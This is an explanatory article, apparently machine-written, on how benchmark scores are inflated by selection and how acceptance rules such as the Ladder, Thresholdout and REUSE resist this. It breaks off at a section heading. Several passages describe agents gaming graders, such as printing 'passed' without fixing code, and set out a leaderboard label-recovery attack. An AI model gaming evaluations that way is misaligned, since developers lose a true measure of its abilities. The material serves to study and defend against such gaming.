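# Benchmarks That Resist Gaming: Measuring Accuracy, Fairness and Robustness in Self-Improving Systems

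## How a benchmark becomes the target of an optimiser

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A grader (code, a model or a person) scores each system's answers, and researchers compare the averages. Benchmarks have also influenced the direction of the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the growth of deep learning to 2012, when a neural network beat all other programs at classifying the images in the ImageNet benchmark. Outperforming the best previous score has since become the usual justification for a new algorithm, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

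People used to do all the competing on benchmarks, but software now does some of it. A self-improving system proposes changes to its own code, prompts, tools, data or weights and keeps those that pass an evaluation. An error in the score can therefore affect which changes the system keeps, as well as mislead people who read the score.

### The loop

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as the weights of a language model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. It defines self-improvement as a lasting change to either part that the agent derives from its own runs. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights.

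The cycle is the same in both cases: propose, score, keep, repeat. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, built a small version in which language models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions. The model starts with a one-sentence instruction. In each round it receives that instruction, a description of the task and four examples that it got wrong, and it writes four new instructions. The loop then tries each of them on an evaluation set of $n$ tasks and computes the gain over the current instruction:

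$$\text{gain}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(c_k,x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(c_0,x_i)$$

Here $c_0$ is the current instruction, $c_k$ is the $k$-th rewrite, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer to task $x_i$ and 0 for a wrong one. If the largest of the four gains is above zero, the rewrite that achieved it replaces the current instruction, and the next round starts from it.

The score on those $n$ tasks is the selection target, but the developers care about population performance. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as $V(A)=\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}[s(A,W)]$, the expected score $s$ of system $A$ on a task $W$ drawn from $Q$, the whole distribution of tasks that the benchmark samples. The loop makes a false promotion when it keeps a change that does not raise $V$.

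If a developer finishes a system and scores it once on randomly drawn tasks, the score is an unbiased estimate of population performance because its errors average out to zero. Choosing between systems by their scores introduces bias. When two candidates are equally good, the loop keeps the one that got luckier, so the survivors' scores are too high on average. Selection also exploits systematic errors. If a benchmark gives credit for a certain kind of wrong answer, a search that keeps high scorers will collect candidates that give that kind of answer, even if the search has no information about the flaw. A team of developers that tries many variants and publishes the best is an optimiser in the same sense.

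### Four gaps between score and quality

Selection can exploit at least four differences between a score and the quality that people want.

- Chance in a finite sample of tasks: a candidate that can solve half of all such tasks happens to solve 12 of the 16 in the evaluation set, and the loop keeps it.
- Flaws in the grader: the grader searches a log file for the word "passed", and a candidate prints that word without repairing the program.
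- Omitted properties: a speech recogniser becomes more accurate on average and less accurate for speakers of one dialect, while the selection target contains only the average.
- A difference between benchmark tasks and real use: a coding agent improves at bugs that come with a full written description, while its users mostly send one-line complaints.

All of these are plausible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, note that speech recognition systems still perform unequally along racial lines. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer to the real world among the standing complaints against benchmarks. As for graders, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks. In paired comparisons, they measured score inflation of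 0.45 to 1.00. Score inflation, $G=S_{\text{exploit}}-S_{\text{intended}}$, is the score an agent gets through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. In one case, the task was to discover an efficient sorting procedure. The agent submitted an optimal procedure that had already been published, and the grader awarded the full reward of 1.0 although the agent's record showed no search of its own.

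The sorting case also shows that the gaps overlap. The grader applied its own rule correctly, but the task was flawed because an agent could complete it by recall. The score therefore had poor construct validity, meaning it did not measure the ability it was supposed to measure.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular, blunter version is that people who aim at a measure ruin it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, most of which have a natural counterpart among the gaps.

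In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, $M=G+\text{noise}$, so selecting for a high $M$ selects for both a high $G$ and high noise. This model closely fits chance variation in a finite sample. It also covers some properties that the measure omits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, where the "noise" is everything about a player that height leaves out.

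In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. The gap that most closely matches this is the difference between benchmark tasks and real use, but the match is loose because a benchmark can misrepresent real work before any selection takes place. Some properties that a benchmark omits also fit here. For example, robustness may rise with accuracy among ordinary candidates and stop doing so only among the highest scorers.

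Causal Goodhart involves an action that changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goals exploits the first party's measure. Flaws in the grader can produce either, and this is where the scheme fits self-improving systems least well. A language model that reads the grader's code and writes an answer to fool it looks adversarial, but a search program that mutates code at random can find the same exploit without having any goals. Shao and colleagues point out that an invalid scoring path can produce a misleading score without any strategic behaviour. The score is the same in each case, so classifying the failure requires a record of how the candidate was produced. The scheme also assumes that a regulator measures and an agent responds, while a self-improving system may both write the candidates and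 help to judge them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the term "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and doubts that Goodhart's original law was about regressional effects. The second doubt has some force because no regularity collapses in the regressional case. High scorers are still better on average than low scorers, but by less than their scores suggest.

The harm from selection depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that, among the top scores, a higher measure goes with a lower goal. Sampling error over hundreds of tasks is close to normal, but the error from a grader exploit looks more like the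 thick-tailed case, since a few candidates gain nearly the whole scale without doing the work. If that comparison holds, more search gives diminishing returns when the grader is sound and can make the chosen system worse when the grader is flawed.

### The best of 100 equal candidates

Chance is the one gap whose size follows from arithmetic. Take 100 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and score each on 500 tasks with independent results, as if every answer were the toss of a fair coin. The standard error of one score is

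$$e=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{500}}\approx 0.0224,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. The expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution is

$$\kappa_K=K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution, a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For $K=100$ the integral comes to about 2.51. The best candidate will therefore score about $2.51\times 2.24\approx 5.6$ points too high: a result near 55.6% for a system that is right half the time. If the current system also has a true accuracy of 50% and a score from the same kind of test, the loop will replace it about 99 times in 100, and every replacement will be a false promotion.

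The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.4 points for 10 candidates to 7.2 points for 1,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

Candidates in practice differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang give the formula. If true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the measurement errors are independent with standard error $e$, the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by

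$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K.$$

With $s=0$, this again gives 5.6 points. With $s=e$, the winner leads the average candidate by about 7.9 points, and half of that lead is real. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same bias in decision analysis, where planners rank options by uncertain estimates of value.

The problem gets worse when most proposals are harmful, as they were in Hu and Tang's runs. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of later ones improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If a change makes a system 2 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 2 points, the loop will accept the change about 16% of the time, and the average reported gain in those cases will be about 1 point.

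Public leaderboards show a milder form of this effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They repeatedly drew a sample of 268 tasks, ranked the systems again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller sample, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.90 points. That is far below 5.6, because few of the 173 systems are close enough to compete for first place, all face the same tasks and so share much of their luck, and the standard error is smaller at 79% than at 50%. Even so, 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation.

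Loops with small evaluation sets do much worse. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, the final score on 16 selection tasks exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Some of the excess built up because the loop reused the same tasks in every round. The one-round calculation does not include this effect, called adaptive overfitting. A model can still improve when its score is inflated, but the selection scores alone would not have shown which models in these runs did. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller model with 16 selection tasks gained 13.7 points on held-out tasks. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' queries, the same procedure raised the selection score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, within its margin of error.

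A held-out set separates them. If the best of the 100 equal candidates is tested on 500 fresh tasks, its expected score drops back to 50%. But fresh tasks from the same source, with the same grader and scoring rule, leave the other three gaps unchanged. For example, an exploit that works on the evaluation set will usually work on the held-out set too.

### Measuring what accuracy leaves out

The obvious remedy for omitted properties is to measure them. Fairness metrics compare how a system treats different groups, and three of them cover most cases. Let $f(X)$ be the system's decision on input $X$, where 1 means acceptance, let $Y$ be the correct decision, and let $a$ and $b$ be two values of group membership $A$.

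Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means that the system accepts the same share of each group. The gap is

$$\left|P(f(X)=1\mid A=a)-P(f(X)=1\mid A=b)\right|.$$

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, means that the system is wrong equally often about people who deserve acceptance, and equally often about people who do not:

$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\left|P(f(X)=1\mid Y=y,A=a)-P(f(X)=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\right|.$$

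The swap test changes a demographic term in each input $x_i$, such as a name or a pronoun, to produce $x'_i$, and counts how often the output changes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq f(x'_i)\right].$$

Zero is the ideal value for all three, but they can conflict. Suppose that 60% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30% in another. A perfect predictor would have an error-rate gap of zero but a selection-rate gap of 30 points. None of the three can serve as a selection target by itself, because a program that rejects every applicant gets a perfect result on each.

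Robustness measures are accuracies under harder conditions. For small input changes such as typing errors, let $t$ be a random change from a set $T$ that should not affect the answer, and let $y_i$ be the correct output for $x_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\mathbf{1}\left[f(t(x_i))=y_i\right].$$

Accuracy under attack replaces the random change with the most damaging one within a permitted size $\epsilon$:

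$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

Evaluators can seldom compute that minimum exactly. They run an attack that searches for it, and a weak attack makes the system look more robust than it is. Accuracy on the worst-served group is simpler:

$$\min_{g}P(f(X)=Y\mid A=g).$$

Suppose the target leaves out this last figure. A system is 95% accurate on a majority group that makes up 90% of tasks and 60% accurate on a minority group that makes up the other 10%, so its average accuracy is 91.5%. A change that raises majority accuracy to 97% but lowers minority accuracy to 50% raises the average to 92.3%, so a loop that selects on average accuracy will favour it.

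Adding worst-group accuracy to the evaluation reveals the loss, but this measure is less precise than average accuracy. In a set of 500 tasks, only 50 come from the minority group, and the standard error of its accuracy is about 7 points, compared with little more than 1 point for the average. A real drop of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

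## Kaggle, ImageNet and Chatbot Arena: reusing one test for many entrants

The calculation for the best of 100 equal candidates assumed that nobody used earlier scores to design later candidates, but entrants in machine-learning competitions routinely do. Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, gives entrants a training set with correct labels and a test set without them. Entrants submit predicted labels for the test set, and Kaggle scores them on one part of it and posts the result on a public leaderboard. Scores on the rest of the test set determine the final ranking, which appears on a private leaderboard that Kaggle publishes only at the end. The public part is therefore an evaluation set that hundreds of teams may reuse, and the private part is a held-out set.

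### Recovering hidden labels from scores

Each public score carries a little information about the hidden labels. If an entrant changes one predicted label and the accuracy rises, the new label is correct. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a much faster attack, which requires no training data and no model. Suppose that the public part has $n$ tasks, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. The attacker then takes four steps:

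1. Submit $k$ lists of $n$ random labels.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that were right at least half the time.
4. For each task, submit the label that most of the kept lists gave.

With 4,000 tasks, the accuracy of a random list of labels has a standard deviation of 0.8 points around 50%, and the lists that beat chance average about 50.6%. The errors of many independent lists partly cancel out in a majority vote. If the attacker submits 400 lists and keeps the 200 or so that beat chance, their majority vote is right on about 57% of the public tasks. The highest-scoring single list of the 400 would be right on only about 52.3%.

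As long as $k$ is small compared with $n$, the false gain in accuracy is roughly

$$0.225\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Blum and Hardt prove that the attacker's gain grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of tasks. At that rate, four times as many submissions double the gain, and four times as many tasks halve it. If the attacker merely picked the luckiest list, the gain would grow far more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

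The attacker has learned nothing that applies to other tasks. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 were used for the public leaderboard. The majority vote's accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. As precautions, Kaggle limited how often a team could submit and rounded the scores. Rounding to five decimal places does not stop the attack, which still works when the rounding error is as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 tasks.

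### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin $\eta$. Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the error rate of submission $f_t$ on the evaluation set $S$, and let $R_{t-1}$ be the last published error rate, which starts at infinity. The Ladder publishes

$$R_t=\begin{cases}[R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

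where the brackets round to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Most of the attacker's random lists now produce the same answer, the old score, so the attacker cannot tell which of them beat chance.

With a suitable margin, the published score stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far. Over $k$ submissions, the largest discrepancy is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

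The proof counts the possible leaderboard histories. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so an entrant can make only about $1/\eta$ improvements of size $\eta$. A list of the rounds in which they occurred, with the new scores, contains everything the entrant has learned from the leaderboard. The number of such lists is limited. Given the entrant's strategy, each list determines all submissions in advance, so the usual error bound for candidates chosen beforehand applies to the submissions from all the lists together. A smaller margin $\eta$ gives finer scores but allows more possible lists, and balancing these two effects gives the cube root. Sun and colleagues count possible histories in a similar way to control errors in self-improving agents.

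The guarantee covers only the best submission so far. This restriction makes the guarantee possible, because under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than $n^2$ submissions that adapt to earlier answers. The bound is also loose. With its unstated constants set to 1, it is 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 tasks.

In Blum and Hardt's simulations the Ladder did much better than that. They used a version that sets its own margin, $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task difference between the new submission and the previous best. Even against an attack adapted to the Ladder, the bias was no larger than would be expected by luck from $k$ random lists. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality through the Ladder, and only a few places in the top ten changed.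 Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest leaderboard, but it didn't test whether the Ladder helps a corrupted one. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets entrants severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the sample is small.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, approach the same problem by adding noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between an analyst and a "holdout" set, which is really an evaluation set because its results feed back into the analyst's choices. The analyst has full access to the training data and asks for the accuracy of one classifier after another. For each classifier, Thresholdout does the following:

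1. It computes accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it has added random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus fresh noise and deducts one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the threshold is 3 points, the training set is large and the holdout set has 4,000 examples, the attacker nearly always gets back a training accuracy that he or she already knew, because random classifiers almost always score within 3 points of 50% on the holdout set. The noise protects the answers that do depend on the holdout set by making the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing any single holdout example only slightly changes the probability of any given sequence of answers. An analyst who works from those answers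 therefore cannot overfit much to individual examples.

The theorem promises that, with probability $1-\beta$, all answers to $m$ queries lie within $\tau$ of population performance for as long as the analyst has overfitted the training set fewer than $B$ times. When Dwork and colleagues' settings are put into their bound, a sufficient size for the holdout set is

$$n\ge\frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

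The required number of examples depends on the number of queries only through its logarithm, so a holdout set can in principle remain reliable for an enormous number of queries. But the constant in the formula is large. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the formula requires about 69 million examples. If the analyst had fixed the 1,000 classifiers in advance, about 2,100 would be enough. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may need far fewer examples when the analyst is not trying to defeat it.

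### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ordinary researchers overfit their benchmarks in this way. By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, for almost ten years. Recht's team built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same labelling instructions. They then tested old and new models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

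Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
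| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the old and new distributions of images, and chance in the new sample. Chance is too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about 1 point. They separated the other two by comparing older and newer models. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so adaptive overfitting should make their gains shrink on new images. Their gains grew instead, with each additional point on the old ImageNet test corresponding to 1.1 points on the new one, and each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test to 1.7.

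"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that its new images were slightly harder than the originals. To test how much the choice of images matters, it compared three test sets drawn from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, which differed in how many workers had agreed that an image showed its class. Where average agreement was 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points below the original benchmark. At 85% it was 3.2 points below, and at 93% it was 2.1 points above. Worker agreement does not fully explain the drop, because it averaged only 71% on the original images, which should therefore have been the hardest. The comparison also cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same number of points.

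A simple model shows how accuracy can fall while the ranking stays intact. Recht and colleagues give each classifier $j$ a skill $s_j$ and each image a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected accuracy is then

$$\alpha_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Consider two classifiers with skills 1.5 and 1.0 and a test with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. They score 85.6% and 76.0%. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 76.0% and 63.8%. Both drop by about 10 points or more, yet the better one stays ahead and its lead widens. The order survives because all classifiers face the same shift along a single scale of difficulty. If one classifier were better at animals and the other at vehicles, a change in the mix of images could reverse their order. Recht and colleagues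 offer the model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle allows a cleaner test because it usually splits each test set at random, so the public and private parts come from the same distribution. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and examined the 34 scored by accuracy in most detail.

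In 33 of the 34 competitions, private accuracy rose almost one for one with public accuracy. The organisers of the other competition confirmed that its split was not properly random. In most competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 percentage points, and public accuracy was not consistently higher. Five competitions had larger differences: the one with the faulty split, three in which one part of the test set had between 90 and 209 examples, and one whose roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people.

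The submissions with the best public scores should be the most overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10%. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, these scored about 1 point higher on the public leaderboard than on the private one. Under a stricter statistical test, most of the competitions with the most submissions had more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, although the test treated submissions as independent when many came from similar models. Overfitting probably occurred, but it was small even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

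Rankings are more fragile than scores because, where many entrants have nearly equal scores, small random differences can move a team many places without any overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues left rankings out of their analysis for this reason. Sometimes, however, a drop in rank has a clear cause. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson in which the leading team on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because some public scores were overfitted.

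Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why people overfit so little. Researchers may informally follow the Ladder's rule, paying attention only to results that clearly beat the previous best. They also tend to test similar models, which make many of the same mistakes and so leave few opportunities to overfit the test set. A self-improving system doesn't automatically have either protection. Hu and Tang's loop accepted any gain above zero, on as few as 16 tasks.

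### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, has no fixed set of questions to memorise. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a user writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

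$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the operators let a few companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

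Luck can account for only part of a rise that large. If ten equally good variants each received 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, chance would inflate the best one's rating by only about 10 points, or about 13 for the best of 27. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and with that many votes most of the spread would reflect what voters actually prefer. A company that develops ten variants and releases the best has therefore arguably earned most of its higher rating, provided that it releases the version it tested and that pleasing Arena voters is the same as being a better model. Singh and colleagues found no rule requiring companies to release the version they tested.

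Access to data bears on that assumption. Companies whose models appear in more contests collect more prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard resembles the training data, so the result shows a large advantage on Arena-style questions but not how much of it carries over to other uses.

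Removing models also makes the ratings less reliable, because the rating method infers strength from shared opponents and the removed models no longer face current ones. The operators listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had dropped out of the contests without announcement, 64% of them open-weight or open-source.

Several of the study's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In November 2024, Cohere had asked the operators why one of its models appeared so rarely. The next month the operators published a policy committing to consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues continued to see disparities. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants, for example at three per provider at a time. They also want it to retire models evenly across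 licence types, announce every removal, and return to the operators' original sampling method, which gives more contests to pairs whose order is uncertain. If every score were published, a company could still choose its best variant, but readers could see how many it had tried and discount the result.

### How far to trust a ranking

Moritz Hardt co-wrote the papers on the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle competitions. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks were "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. The ImageNet results suggest one reason. A researcher using the old test to choose between AlexNet and ResNet-152 would have picked the better model, even though both scored more than 10 points higher on it than on the new images.

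Choosing between close competitors is much harder. Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the leader of the photo-quality competition's public leaderboard with each of the next nine entries. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader. A self-improving system usually faces this kind of choice, because each new version differs only slightly from the one it would replace.

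## REUSE: accepting changes over 200 rounds on one evaluation set

Sun and colleagues designed an acceptance rule for such narrow choices, called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). It lets a self-improving system use the same evaluation set for a whole run, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change the system accepts raises population performance. At $\alpha=0.05$, at most one run in twenty should contain any false promotions.

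### Three sources of false promotion

Suppose a system considers eight candidates per round and accepts a candidate if its gain is significant at the 5% level. If all eight are useless and their results are independent, at least one will pass 34% of the time. This error comes from picking the best within a round, and testing over many rounds adds to it. In 200 rounds the system makes 1,600 comparisons, and if every candidate is exactly as good as the one it would replace, about 80 will pass. The usual remedy for both sources of error is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. Each candidate then has to pass at a level of 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003, which requires a measured gain of 4.0 standard errors.

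The third source is that earlier results shape later proposals. Suppose a proposer tries small edits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, with no effect on average. It records every edit with a measured gain of at least 1.5 standard errors, which happens by luck about once in 15 tries. After about 135 tries, it has nine such edits. If their effects are independent and add up, a candidate that combines all nine has a measured gain of at least $9\times1.5/\sqrt{9}=4.5$ standard errors, so it passes the corrected test even though its true gain is zero.

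The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this because it assumes that the candidates were constructed without using the evaluation set. A useless candidate chosen in advance has a 0.00003 chance of passing. That probability does not apply to the proposer in the example, which built its candidate by choosing edits that had already scored well on these tasks by luck.

### Accept, reject and nothing else

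REUSE first limits what the proposer can learn. The proposer may study a separate development set as closely as it likes, but from the evaluation set it receives only decisions: which candidate the system accepted, if any. Each candidate then goes through a paired sign test:

1. Run the candidate and the current system on the same $n$ tasks.
2. Count the tasks that only the candidate solves, $n_+$, and the tasks that only the current system solves, $n_-$. Ignore the rest.
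3. Let $M=n_++n_-$, and compute the probability that $M$ tosses of a fair coin would give at least $n_+$ heads.
4. Accept the candidate only if this probability is at most $\delta_{t,p}/2$.

The other half of $\delta_{t,p}$ pays for a lower confidence bound on the size of the gain. The error budget for one comparison is

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{N},\qquad N=K^{p}\cdot K\cdot\binom{t-1}{p}.$$

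Here $t$ is the current round, $p$ is the number of changes accepted so far, $K$ is the number of candidates per round, and $\alpha$ is the error allowed for the whole run. The first two fractions divide $\alpha$ among rounds and values of $p$. Each of them adds up to 1 over an infinite sequence, so the run's length doesn't have to be set in advance.

The number $N$ counts everything the proposer could have submitted at this point. The $p$ promotions could have fallen in any $p$ of the $t-1$ rounds before round $t$, which gives the binomial coefficient $\binom{t-1}{p}$. In each round with a promotion, the system could have accepted any of $K$ candidates, which gives $K^p$. The last factor of $K$ covers the candidates in the current round. For example, with two candidates per round, one promotion and $t=3$, there are four possible histories and eight possible comparisons.

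Counting histories makes the sign test valid again. As in the proof behind the Ladder, the decisions so far determine the next candidates, so one could list every possible candidate before drawing the evaluation set. The sign test therefore has its stated error rate for each possible comparison, and these error rates sum to at most $\alpha$.

### The smallest detectable gain

A stricter test misses more real improvements. Sun and colleagues show that, for large evaluation sets, a candidate starts to pass reliably when its true gain exceeds about

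$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2dL}{n}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2}{\delta_{t,p}},$$

where $d$ is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds. With $K=8$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $d=0.1$, the threshold changes as follows:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible comparisons | $\delta_{t,p}$ | Detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | $1.6\times10^{-3}$ | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
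| 100 | 0 | 8 | $3.1\times10^{-7}$ | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 642 million | $3.9\times10^{-16}$ | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |

The budget shrinks by a factor of four trillion between the first row and the last, but the threshold only slightly more than doubles, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. The formula is somewhat stricter than necessary at this size. If the two systems differ on exactly 200 of 2,000 tasks, the sign test requires 123 wins in round 1 (a measured gain of 2.3 points) and 157 wins in the last case (a gain of 5.7 points).

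A cleverer rule probably could not use much lower thresholds than REUSE. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that defeats lower thresholds even though it sees only whether each candidate was accepted. It adds a random component to a small real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the random component happens to raise the score on the evaluation set. Each acceptance identifies one such component, and after enough of them the proposer combines the components into a candidate that passes with no real gain. To stop it, $L$ has to grow about as fast as it does in REUSE. The result covers rules that compare a standardised gain with thresholds set in advance, and the construction uses graded scores, so a rule for pass/fail tasks might do better.

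Many agent benchmarks are too small for a test this strict. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold and guided the search with 48 tasks from one programming benchmark or 64 from another. Even with one candidate per round, REUSE would accept a first change only if the agent solved at least eight more tasks and still solved every task it had solved before. That is a gain of 17 percentage points on 48 tasks, or 12.5 on 64. By the end of the search, Darzi and colleagues' own method had produced agents that beat the starting agent by 4 to 8 points on held-out tasks.

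### Eight rules on one classification task

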